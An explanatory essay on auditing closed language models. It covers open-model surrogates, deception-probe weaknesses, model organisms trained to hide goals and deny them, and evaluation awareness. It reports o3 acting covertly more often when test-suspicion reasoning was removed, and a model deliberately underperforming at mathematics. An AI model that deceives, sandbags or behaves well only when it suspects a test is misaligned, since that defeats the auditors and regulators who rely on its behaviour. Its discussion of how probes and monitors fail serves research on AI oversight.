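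The close match is due in large part to how Xu and colleagues define use. They count a placeholder as used if the reply visibly reflects its content or a decision based on it, and the labellers could judge only from the text. If a chatbot offered worse terms to customers from certain postcodes without revealing this in its reply, the labellers would probably have marked the postcode as unused, and a surrogate that agreed with them would have missed the discrimination too.

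Sightline can also set its threshold so that, on average, it misses at most a chosen share (such as 1%) of used placeholders, if new calls resemble the labelled ones. But the results for supposedly closed models are Macro-F1 scores and don't include this miss rate.

### Four measures of surrogate fidelity

Attention in an open model may show what a closed model's reply reflects without showing what caused the closed model to write it. Researchers can test causes by removing part of a prompt and seeing how the answer changes. *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper from Meta, does this with eleven models and compares the effects across them.

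Five of the eleven models, Llama 3.1-8B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, ran on the researchers' own hardware. The other six ran on hosted services, and the study treats them as closed. Of those six, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed in the sense used here. The rest are larger Llama models whose weights anyone can download.

The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that should settle it. For each prompt x, the researchers computed the log-odds of the two answers:

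ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false)

As the earlier formula for log-odds showed, ℓ is also the dot product of the model's final activation vector z with a fixed direction v. The researchers then removed one segment i of the prompt, usually a sentence, and computed the change:

Δℓ_i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

This change is the segment's attribution. Suppose a model is asked whether a saver fare is refundable, and its log-odds of "true" are −4 with the whole passage and −1 without the sentence "Saver fares are non-refundable". That sentence's attribution is −4 − (−1) = −3, so it pushed the model strongly towards "false".

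*Surrogate Fidelity* compares models by the squared correlation (r²), the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The study defines four kinds of fidelity between a surrogate (S) and its target (T).

- Prediction fidelity compares the answers: F_pred = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T).
- Attribution fidelity compares the effects of removing each segment: F_attr = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T).
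- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal quantities. One version uses attention to each segment, α: F_attn = r²(α_S, α_T).
- Cross-level fidelity tests whether the surrogate's internals predict the target's attributions: F_cross = r²(α_S, Δℓ_T).

Two further mechanistic measures follow from the geometry. If removing a segment shifts the final vector by Δz, then

Δℓ = Δz·v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v)

so an attribution depends on how far the vector moves and on how closely the movement lines up with v. F_mag is the r² between two models' values of ‖Δz‖, and F_align is the r² between their cosines.

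### Agreement on answers and on reasons

The table gives the median on BoolQ. Prediction and attribution cover all pairs of models, while the mechanistic measures cover only pairs among the five models with accessible internals. Cross-level fidelity uses each of those five to predict every other model.

| Measure | What an auditor needs from the target | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-probabilities | 0.718 |
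| Attribution, by sentence | Log-probabilities, with and without each sentence | 0.451 |
| Attribution, by word | Log-probabilities, with and without each word | 0.168 |
| Attention | Internals | 0.904 |
| Size of the shift (F_mag) | Internals | 0.843 |
| Direction of the shift (F_align) | Internals | 0.201 |
| Cross-level, from attention | Log-probabilities, with and without each sentence | 0.002 |

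Two models that give similar answers may therefore base them on different parts of the prompt. For pairs of an open and a hosted model, the medians were somewhat lower, at 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution by sentence. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall, since even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913. Some of the 0.451 agreement, however, isn't about content. When the researchers shuffled attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers, 0.175 remained, mostly because deleting the question disturbs every model in a similar way. Restricting the comparison to sentences from the passage gave 0.404, with only 0.017 left after shuffling.

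Explaining a closed model by showing what an open one attends to is risky. In the attention results, patterns agreed at about 0.90 between models but predicted almost none of the variation in another model's attributions, so high agreement between surrogates shows only that they attend to the same places.

This comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because attention weights are never negative, while attributions can be positive or negative. When the researchers ignored the sign, average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of attributions, or 14% for passage sentences alone. The size of the shift in the surrogate's final vector explained 42.5% for passage sentences. An open model's internals can thus give some idea of which sentences influence another model, but a much poorer idea of the direction of that influence.

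The low agreement also bears on transfer maps. Suppose a linear map M turns the surrogate's final vectors into the target's, and also preserves the answer direction, so that z_T ≈ M z_S and Mᵀv_T ≈ c v_S for some constant c. Then

ℓ_T = z_T·v_T ≈ z_S·(Mᵀv_T) ≈ c ℓ_S

and the same holds for attributions, so both fidelities should be close to 1. An auditor with log-probabilities can therefore rule out an accurate map of this kind without seeing the target's activations. This wouldn't rule out a map that preserves some other direction, such as one for lying, and models could still share features in the looser sense of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

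### Holding the correct answer fixed

Pooling true and false questions accounts for part of the gap between prediction and attribution. If two models' log-odds average +5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average, then r² over an equal mix of questions is (25/26)², or about 0.92, even when the two models' deviations are completely unrelated. This r² is high because both models answer correctly, and it doesn't measure whether the same questions are difficult for both. Attributions mostly avoid this problem because each one is a difference between two log-odds on the same question.

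*Surrogate Fidelity* therefore repeats the comparison with the correct answer held fixed.

| BoolQ questions | Prediction | Attribution, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is true, and both models get it right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is false, and both models get it right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

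The gap narrows in the second row and slightly reverses in the third. Among questions that both models answer correctly, attribution agrees far better than prediction. Selecting for correct answers reduces the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r² for prediction, so the last two rows don't establish that models share reasons more than answers. They do show that a high pooled prediction score is weak evidence that two models have similar confidence.

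Pooled prediction is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 model pairs, its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by attribution, so pairs that agree more on answers also tend to agree more on reasons.

### When one sentence dominates

An average r² also hides large differences between prompts. The researchers looked more closely at GPT-4o and its best open surrogate, Qwen 2.5-14B. For each prompt, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. This measure, which they call support, is the largest attribution in favour of the answer Qwen gave. In the saver-fare example, the answer is "false" and the sentence has an attribution of −3, so it supports the answer with a strength of 3.

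On the one-third of prompts with the most support, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On those high-support prompts, a randomly chosen sentence would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match 63% of the time. Qwen's match rates on the high-support and remaining prompts were 76% and 43% with GPT-4.1, and 83% and 46% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On Qwen's high-support prompts, two hosted models matched each other about as often as Qwen matched either of them.

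This screen is practical because the auditor can compute support from the open model alone. The surrogate's confidence in its answer can't replace support, since ranking prompts by confidence didn't raise the match rate for any of the twelve pairings of two surrogates with six hosted targets.

The screen works much less well for answers of "false". These answers often depend on something the passage leaves out, and no single deletion can reveal the influence of a missing sentence.

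A more serious problem for auditors is that the open model shares a top sentence with the target less often when only the target makes a mistake. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, they shared a top sentence on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly, the rate was 40% to 49%, no better than on low-support prompts. An open model that behaves properly is therefore a poor guide to why a closed model misled a customer.

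### Measuring fidelity at the level of the claim

An auditor should test a surrogate on the kind of thing the claim is about. If the claim is that a closed model gives a certain answer, matching answers from the two models are relevant evidence. If the claim is that a particular instruction caused the answer, the auditor should remove that instruction from both models' prompts and compare the effects. Neither test is enough to support a claim about an internal feature.

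The change to the prompt should also match the claim. In a separate experiment on 400 reasoning questions, the researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives. The shifts in log-odds agreed poorly between models, with an average r² of 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed at about 0.84, reached only 0.095. Someone who adds a sales target to an open model's system prompt and sees its answers change therefore learns little about how a closed model would react, though the prompts in this experiment were meant to improve accuracy and didn't apply pressure to deceive.

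Measuring attribution fidelity requires attributions from the closed model, and for those prompts the auditor no longer needs the surrogate. This is the extrapolator's circle again, but here the auditor can avoid it by testing only a sample. If 200 randomly chosen prompts are tested on both models and the top sentence is the same in 160 of them, the match rate on similar prompts is 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The auditor could then use the surrogate alone on thousands of other similar prompts. Since match rates differ so much between correct and incorrect answers, the sample should include enough of the closed model's errors to measure their match rate separately.

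The sample also goes out of date. Gemini returned identical results in five repeated runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with attributions collected about two months earlier, presumably because Google had changed the model or the service.

### Limits of the current evidence

*Surrogate Fidelity* covers only classification tasks, in which a model chooses from a short list of answers. It doesn't cover long replies to customers, which have no single pair of answers to compare, or agents, which may take fifty steps before doing anything harmful. The closed models in the study are also well behind current ones.

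The method also needs log-probabilities, which the current flagships don't provide. Even when a service provides them, it returns them only for the most likely tokens, so an answer to which the model assigns very low probability may be missing. The BoolQ comparison excludes such cases. For the typical pair involving GPT-4.1, this removed about a quarter of the segments, mainly those where the hosted model put the most probability on one answer.

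An auditor could instead ask a closed model the same question many times and count the answers. With n independent samples and a true probability p, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). A thousand samples give an error of about 0.06 if the answers are equally likely, but about 1 if one of them has a probability of 0.1%. On some BoolQ questions, GPT-4.1's log-odds were above 30 in absolute value, or over ten trillion to one. Sampling can't measure how a deletion changes such extreme odds unless the deletion brings them close to even.

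For longer replies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests ways to estimate which sentences of a prompt mattered without using a model's internals. The models it tests include GPT-4o-mini. One of its simpler baselines changes the prompt and scores how much the generated reply deteriorates. An auditor with only text access could use this method directly on the closed model.

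## Checking that a probe detects the property it is named for

A probe can transfer to another model perfectly and still not detect lying. With a perfect map, the converted probe gives every text the same score as the original, so it repeats all of the original's mistakes. Suppose an auditor fits a probe on an open airline chatbot, using "Deceive the customer" as the system prompt for every lie and "Be honest" for every honest answer. A probe that only detects which prompt the model received will have an AUROC of 1 on this data and on a closed model tested with the same two prompts. Real airlines don't put "Deceive the customer" in their system prompts, so the monitor would never go off in use, and the auditor might take the lack of alarms as evidence that the closed model is honest.

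Lie detection is especially prone to this problem because models rarely lie unless encouraged to, so researchers mostly collect lies by asking for them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that probes built from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions learn to detect which kind of instruction the model was given. When tested on a model's own answers in a game, these probes did not consistently rank actual lies above truthful answers.

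### Reading the instruction instead of the lie

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked each of four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, a thousand factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with instructions in the system prompt to be honest and once with instructions to give a false answer. Probes on the models' activations separated the two sets of replies with AUROCs of at least 0.998.

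But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the reply contained the correct answer, so the model may not have lied at all. A detector of false answers should score those replies like honest ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, 59.2% of the replies passed Kumar's check for a false answer. Even a perfect detector of false answers would then have an AUROC on the full set of only about

0.592 × 1 + 0.408 × 0.5 = 0.796

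The measured 0.998 is too high. When Kumar scored the two groups separately, the AUROC on this model was 0.998 for the verified lies and 0.999 for the rest. On the largest model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998.

Kumar's check is crude because it only matches the exact wording of the reference answer. It counted one reply that placed *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Still, the probe could be detecting false answers only if nearly all the replies that contained the correct answer were also false.

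Kumar suggests that the probe may detect an intention to deceive, which a model could have even when it fails to produce a false answer, or may just register what kind of prompt the model received. Kumar leans towards the second interpretation, though either would give the two groups identical scores. To tell the interpretations apart, researchers would need lies that no system prompt had asked for.

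Probes can also raise false alarms on text that resembles deception but isn't meant to mislead anyone. *Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers only, the beliefs of a medieval peasant, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often had high false-alarm rates.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates truth from three things that usually accompany it: how likely the answer is, what the model's assigned persona believes, and whether the answer follows instructions. In one of its datasets, the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question. All three models tested put over 99% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no" on the wrong answer. A probe that tracks likelihood or obedience will therefore label the wrong answers true and the right answers false.

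### One probe for many kinds of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. It paired the same factual statements with an honest and a dishonest system prompt, and left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes would not learn whether the statement was true. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

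Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes capture the intention to deceive, and that different prompts evoke different intentions. The result is also consistent with the probes mostly detecting how the prompt is worded.

The standard prompts tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Across ten datasets of deceptive replies, a probe based on them had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement for these prompts raised the mean to 0.721. When the researchers picked the best prompts for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean rose to 0.797. On one set of lies about known facts, prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

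The 0.797 is higher than an auditor could expect because it relies on choosing with hindsight. Natarajan and colleagues therefore generated new test sets for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 but ranked among the three best probes for only 8.

A probe's score on its own dataset shows almost nothing about these differences. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also found that using a detector on data unlike its training data could push false-alarm rates to impractical levels.

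In one example, the system prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson and encouraged it to play down problems. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe reacts when a model says something improper for its role, as this truthful answer was.

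An auditor's claim should therefore specify the kind of lie the monitor detects. A test can support the claim that a monitor catches false statements about refund rules made under sales pressure, but not the broader claim that it catches deception.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Lies that nobody asked for matter most to a regulator. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared such lies with instructed ones in Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. In the instructed cases, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous cases, it included a reason to deceive but no instruction, and another language model judged from the reply whether Llama had deceived.

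The average difference between deceptive and honest activations pointed in partly the same direction for spontaneous and instructed lies. The cosine similarity was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed lies than the other way round.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
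| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 |

The last row applies to an auditor who trained a probe only on instructed lies. Under the normal-distribution formula, an AUROC of 0.918 gives a catch rate of about 36% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with about 73% for an AUROC of 0.981. A probe trained on instructed lies did worse when it had to identify the type of lie, recognizing only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

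The experiment used one model and one independent researcher's set of machine-written scenarios. The judge could also identify the lies from the text, because it had the relevant facts. The experiment therefore covers lies the model told without being instructed to, but not lies that a reader of the transcript would miss.

### Rift and a shared geometry of deception

*Rift*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, makes a much stronger claim: that deception has a partly universal geometry across model families. Its anchor texts are 48 neutral prompts, a₁ to a₄₈, and the code for a text x is the list of cosine similarities between its activation vector and theirs:

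r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a₄₈))]

If two models' vectors differed only by a rotation and uniform scaling, both models would produce the same 48 numbers for a text. *Rift* standardizes each model's numbers, trains a probe on those from one model and runs it on those from another.

The test used honest and false answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B gave about 24 facts. The models gave the false answers when invited to play a fiction game or, in a second format, when asked to bluff.

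| Test between model families | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same format for the lies | 0.87 to 0.98, mean 0.933 |
| Different format as well | Mean 0.821 |
| Same format, length matched, Qwen and SmolLM2 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Same format, length matched, Qwen to Phi-3 | Near 0, down from 0.96 |

The honest prompts in *Rift* were shorter than the lying ones, so the paper padded them with filler until the lengths matched. The probe still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, but transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed (an AUROC near 0 means that the probe scored almost every honest answer above almost every lie). The filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so the padding may have broken a probe that worked. Alternatively, the original success may have depended on prompt length. *Rift* does not determine which explanation is correct, and it claims length-robust transfer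 for only two of the three model families.

The abstract gives a more favourable impression. It quotes the 0.933 and states that a length-matched test ruled out prompt length as an explanation, but that test used a different measure of deception and was run only on Qwen. The paper is also inconsistent about whether one or two of the 18 transfers to a different format fell short of statistical significance. Neither problem is unusual in a preprint, but both are reasons to wait for a replication on larger models.

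Even the transfers that held up don't show that the probe detects lying specifically. Filler makes an honest prompt longer, but the prompt still doesn't ask the model to play a fiction game. The bluffing format helps because it changes the wording, but it still tells the model to deceive. If all language models represent "I have been asked to make something up" in similar ways, a probe for that representation could produce every successful result in the table. A better comparison would have the model play a truthful character in the same game.

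### Five controls, from the cheapest to the most demanding

The easiest control to run is a text-only classifier, trained on the same cases as the probe but without activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may still be a convenient monitor, but its success is not evidence that it detects a hidden state. The classifier should be given all the text the model received. Kumar compared the probes with a classifier based on word frequencies and found that the probes' AUROC was 0.44 to 0.52 higher. That classifier was presumably given only the replies, because the system prompts would have revealed the answer. The probes had access to the prompts through the activations, so their advantage may come from the prompts.

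With little extra work, the auditor can also score the test cases along many random directions and along probes trained on shuffled labels. If random directions separate lies from honest answers well, the two groups probably differ in many ways, for example because one has a long extra instruction. The same control matters for steering. When Luikham steered against fabrication with a direction from instructed lies, about 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications became honest answers. Random directions of the same strength turned 35% of them honest, so disturbing the model in any direction accounted for a good part of the effect.

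Matching length and format takes more work because the auditor often has to build new cases. In much of the training data for *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the user follows a true or false answer by asking whether it was accurate, and the model replies yes or no.

| First answer | "Yes, it was accurate" | "No, it wasn't" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Honest | Lie |
| False | Lie | Honest |

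A probe that registers only the word "yes", or only whether the first answer was true, gets an AUROC of 0.5 here if the four cases are equally common. At test time, the researchers often score both replies to the same conversation and take the difference:

contrast = score("Yes") − score("No")

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the length of the conversation, cancels out.

Format includes style, and when Kumar told the largest Gemma model to answer in styles such as a pirate's, a poet's or a small child's, the probe's mean AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. After adding four styles to the training data, Kumar reports an AUROC of 0.983 on four others. However, that experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921, so most of the recovery came from the change of layer.

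For the next control, the auditor leaves one type of lie out of the training data, tests the probe on it, and repeats this for every type. The report should give the worst result as well as the average. In Kumar's 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. A pooled figure can hide such a failure if one type is much more common than the rest. In *AgentDecept*, for example, falsification makes up most of the positive cases, so the combined detector's results are weaker evidence of how well it detects concealment.

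The most demanding control is to verify each example by the model's behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, which is good evidence of what it believes. They then hinted at a different answer and collected replies to the same question in which the model did and didn't switch. The replies could not mention the hint. In Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters, their most flexible probe separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly.

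Researchers who already have instructed lies can run a simpler check by comparing them with the correct answers that the model gave under the same instruction to lie. Because both groups share the instruction, a probe that detects only the instruction will have an AUROC of about 0.5.

Hollinsworth and colleagues partly make this comparison in their tests of sabotage by agents, which makes their results more convincing. Some agents were told to do a hidden side task. The researchers counted a step as positive only once the agent had started on that task, so a probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on all the earlier steps. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. But the negative cases also included every step by agents with no side task, which are easier to tell apart from the positive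 steps. An AUROC computed against the earlier steps alone would be a cleaner test.

### Why nobody has the right labels

All these controls depend on knowing which cases are lies. Regulators worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. All three work at Google DeepMind, which has full access to its own closed models. Giving auditors access to a closed model's activations would therefore not provide the missing labels.

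Labelling a response as deceptive is difficult because it requires knowing what the model believes and intends. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model may also treat a test as fiction. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a published test scenario about a secret service agent hiding a breach from the President, it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and voice.

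A prompt can even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was an error, not a lie.

Labels taken from the chain of thought avoid some of this, since a model that writes down a plan to mislead leaves little doubt about its intent. But these labels miss any deception that the model doesn't write down, and a probe trained on them may only learn to recognize written plans.

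Models trained to have a known hidden property, usually called model organisms, are a partial remedy. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one test, two of the models denied having a particular goal, and only one was lying. Once the reasoning was removed, the two models' transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the best evidence that a probe can detect something the text doesn't contain, which surrogate reading could not do because it uses only the text.

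Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight organisms and 0.81 and 0.83 on two more. Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of the organisms, had found probes ineffective on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more flexible probes on far more varied data (163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds). But a much simpler measure did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. For this measure, they asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes".

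An auditor with a good probe could still miss a hidden goal by questioning the model in the wrong setting. One model organism steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt placed them on the enterprise tier. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt placed the customer on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in the free-tier setting.

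They explain their one clear failure in a similar way. On a model trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They take this as evidence that the model often doesn't believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. That may be right, but then a low score could mean either that the probe failed or that the label was wrong. Smith and colleagues had warned of this difficulty with model organisms, because researchers know what they trained a model to do but still have to work out what it believes.

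## Deciding how much access to the closed model the claim requires

An auditor with a well-tested probe still has to decide how much access to request from the company. With too little access, the auditor can't test the claim, but a company will probably refuse a request for everything it has. How much access the auditor can justify requesting depends on the claim and, if the claim is about lying, on the kind of lie.

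### The case against testing only from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for direct access. An auditor who can only send text and read replies can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and so has to guess which ones matter. For example, ordinary test questions are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

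Access to the internals allows more powerful tests. Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output, so an auditor can use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning, or brief further training, can bring out a harmful ability that safety training suppressed but didn't remove. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers can't properly interpret the results otherwise.

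Casper and colleagues discuss transfer-based attacks, in which an auditor develops a harmful prompt on one model and tries it on another. An open model's gradients can help the auditor find the prompt, and trying it on the closed model requires only text access. The auditor doesn't need to assume that the models share features, because the closed model's reply shows whether the attack worked. But if the attack fails, the auditor learns little, since a different prompt might have succeeded.

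Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about testing from outside. They argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open which audits need deeper access. They also argue that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the model and its developer treat the auditor's queries like any other user's.

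### Models that recognize a test

Some models now seem to behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. Suppose an airline's chatbot guesses that a customer is an auditor because the refund problem is suspiciously tidy. It might answer honestly in that conversation and still mislead real customers. The auditor's transcripts would then be accurate but a poor guide to how the chatbot behaves in normal use.

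*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case for deeper access on this problem. Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, wrote it with AVERI, where Brundage works. Apollo evaluates models for the leading AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

Its clearest evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on a model called o3. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed the parts of its reasoning in which it considered whether it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. (The starting rates differ, presumably because the two experiments used different sets of runs.) Editing a model's reasoning could change its behaviour just by disrupting the reasoning, but disruption alone probably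 wouldn't raise the rate in one experiment and lower it in the other. An evaluator who relied on the 13.2% figure would therefore have considerably underestimated how often o3 acted covertly when it didn't suspect a test.

Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's outputs mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while Anthropic's internal methods found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5%. These methods were probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that puts activations into words. In another analysis, Anthropic used a different tool for turning activations into text and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

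Nobody has a list of the cases in which Mythos Preview really suspected a test, so the 6.5% can't be checked directly. A probe for evaluation awareness could be reacting to something that merely accompanies tests, and deception probes have a similar problem. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal vectors related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

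Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. The Mythos Preview figures don't fully support this. If a model recognizes 7% of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, a true deception rate of 10% would be measured as 9.3%, which is a small error. The error could be far larger if the model mainly recognizes tests of its most serious misbehaviour. A claim that a behaviour is absent is especially vulnerable, because the rare cases that would refute it may be the ones in which the model recognizes the test.

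### Which of these findings an open model could have produced

The 0.8% figure required Mythos Preview's raw reasoning but not its activations. An open model with access to that reasoning could have searched it for remarks about being tested.

An open model could not have produced the 6.5% figure. It could score how much each of the same prompts resembles a test, which would help an auditor find and replace unrealistic scenarios. But whether Mythos Preview noticed the resemblance depends on its own weights. Researchers could use open models to show that unspoken awareness is possible and to develop probes for it, but they would need Mythos Preview's activations to measure how often it occurs in that model.

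For the o3 experiment, the researchers had to edit o3's reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text. Ordinary customers can't do this, but it doesn't require access to activations or weights. Anyone can run the same experiment on an open model, and a positive result would show that a suspicion of being tested can restrain a model's behaviour, but not how large the effect is in o3. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that changes to the system prompt shifted different models' answers in poorly matched ways, so there is little reason to expect edits to their reasoning to have matching effects.

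The evidence from o3 therefore supports giving evaluators the raw chain of thought and permission to edit it, while the evidence from Claude supports giving them activations and the ability to steer. Apollo Research asks for all of these, along with fine-tuning and versions of the model with reduced safety training. It also proposes that external evaluators get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need that access or that an alternative works as well.

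### An experiment that varied access, data and computing power

Auditors can lack data and compute as well as access, though arguments about access often overlook this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far more data or a larger probe could replace access. Cen also co-wrote the earlier argument that black-box access should be the minimum.

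The researchers trained small neural networks to act as the auditor's probe. They varied three resources together:

- Access started with the model's output alone, then added its raw scores or log-probabilities, and then its hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the one nearest the output.
- Data was the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute was the number of parameters in the probe.

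Combinations of resources that score equally well show how much of one resource can make up for a lack of another. A different kind of probe might do better with the same resources, so each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with them.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of them marking group membership. The auditor had to estimate

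gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

from between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

Access adds little here because the gap is a fact about outputs, which the auditor can already see. Suppose an airline's model approves about half of the refund requests from each of two groups, and an auditor submits 50 requests from each. The standard error of the estimated gap is

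√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.1

With 200 requests from each group, the error falls to 0.05. An auditor making this kind of claim should ask for a larger query allowance before asking for activations.

The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who receives the auditor's query but reports the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the nearest input for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. They trained 1,500 more classifiers for this task and tested the auditor's probe on classifiers it had not been trained on.

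With only the yes-or-no answer, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data the auditor had. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average across data amounts and probe sizes. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details of the query that later layers lose. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

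### How access affected lie detection

The third task was lie detection in four open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench*, a public collection of honest and lying replies. In the training cases, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt contained an instruction to answer either honestly or deceptively. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been instructed to deceive and misclassified a statement it otherwise classified correctly.

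Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Without hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 is 0.90 minus the reported gain of about 0.17. So one layer with 100 transcripts did slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without the layer. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

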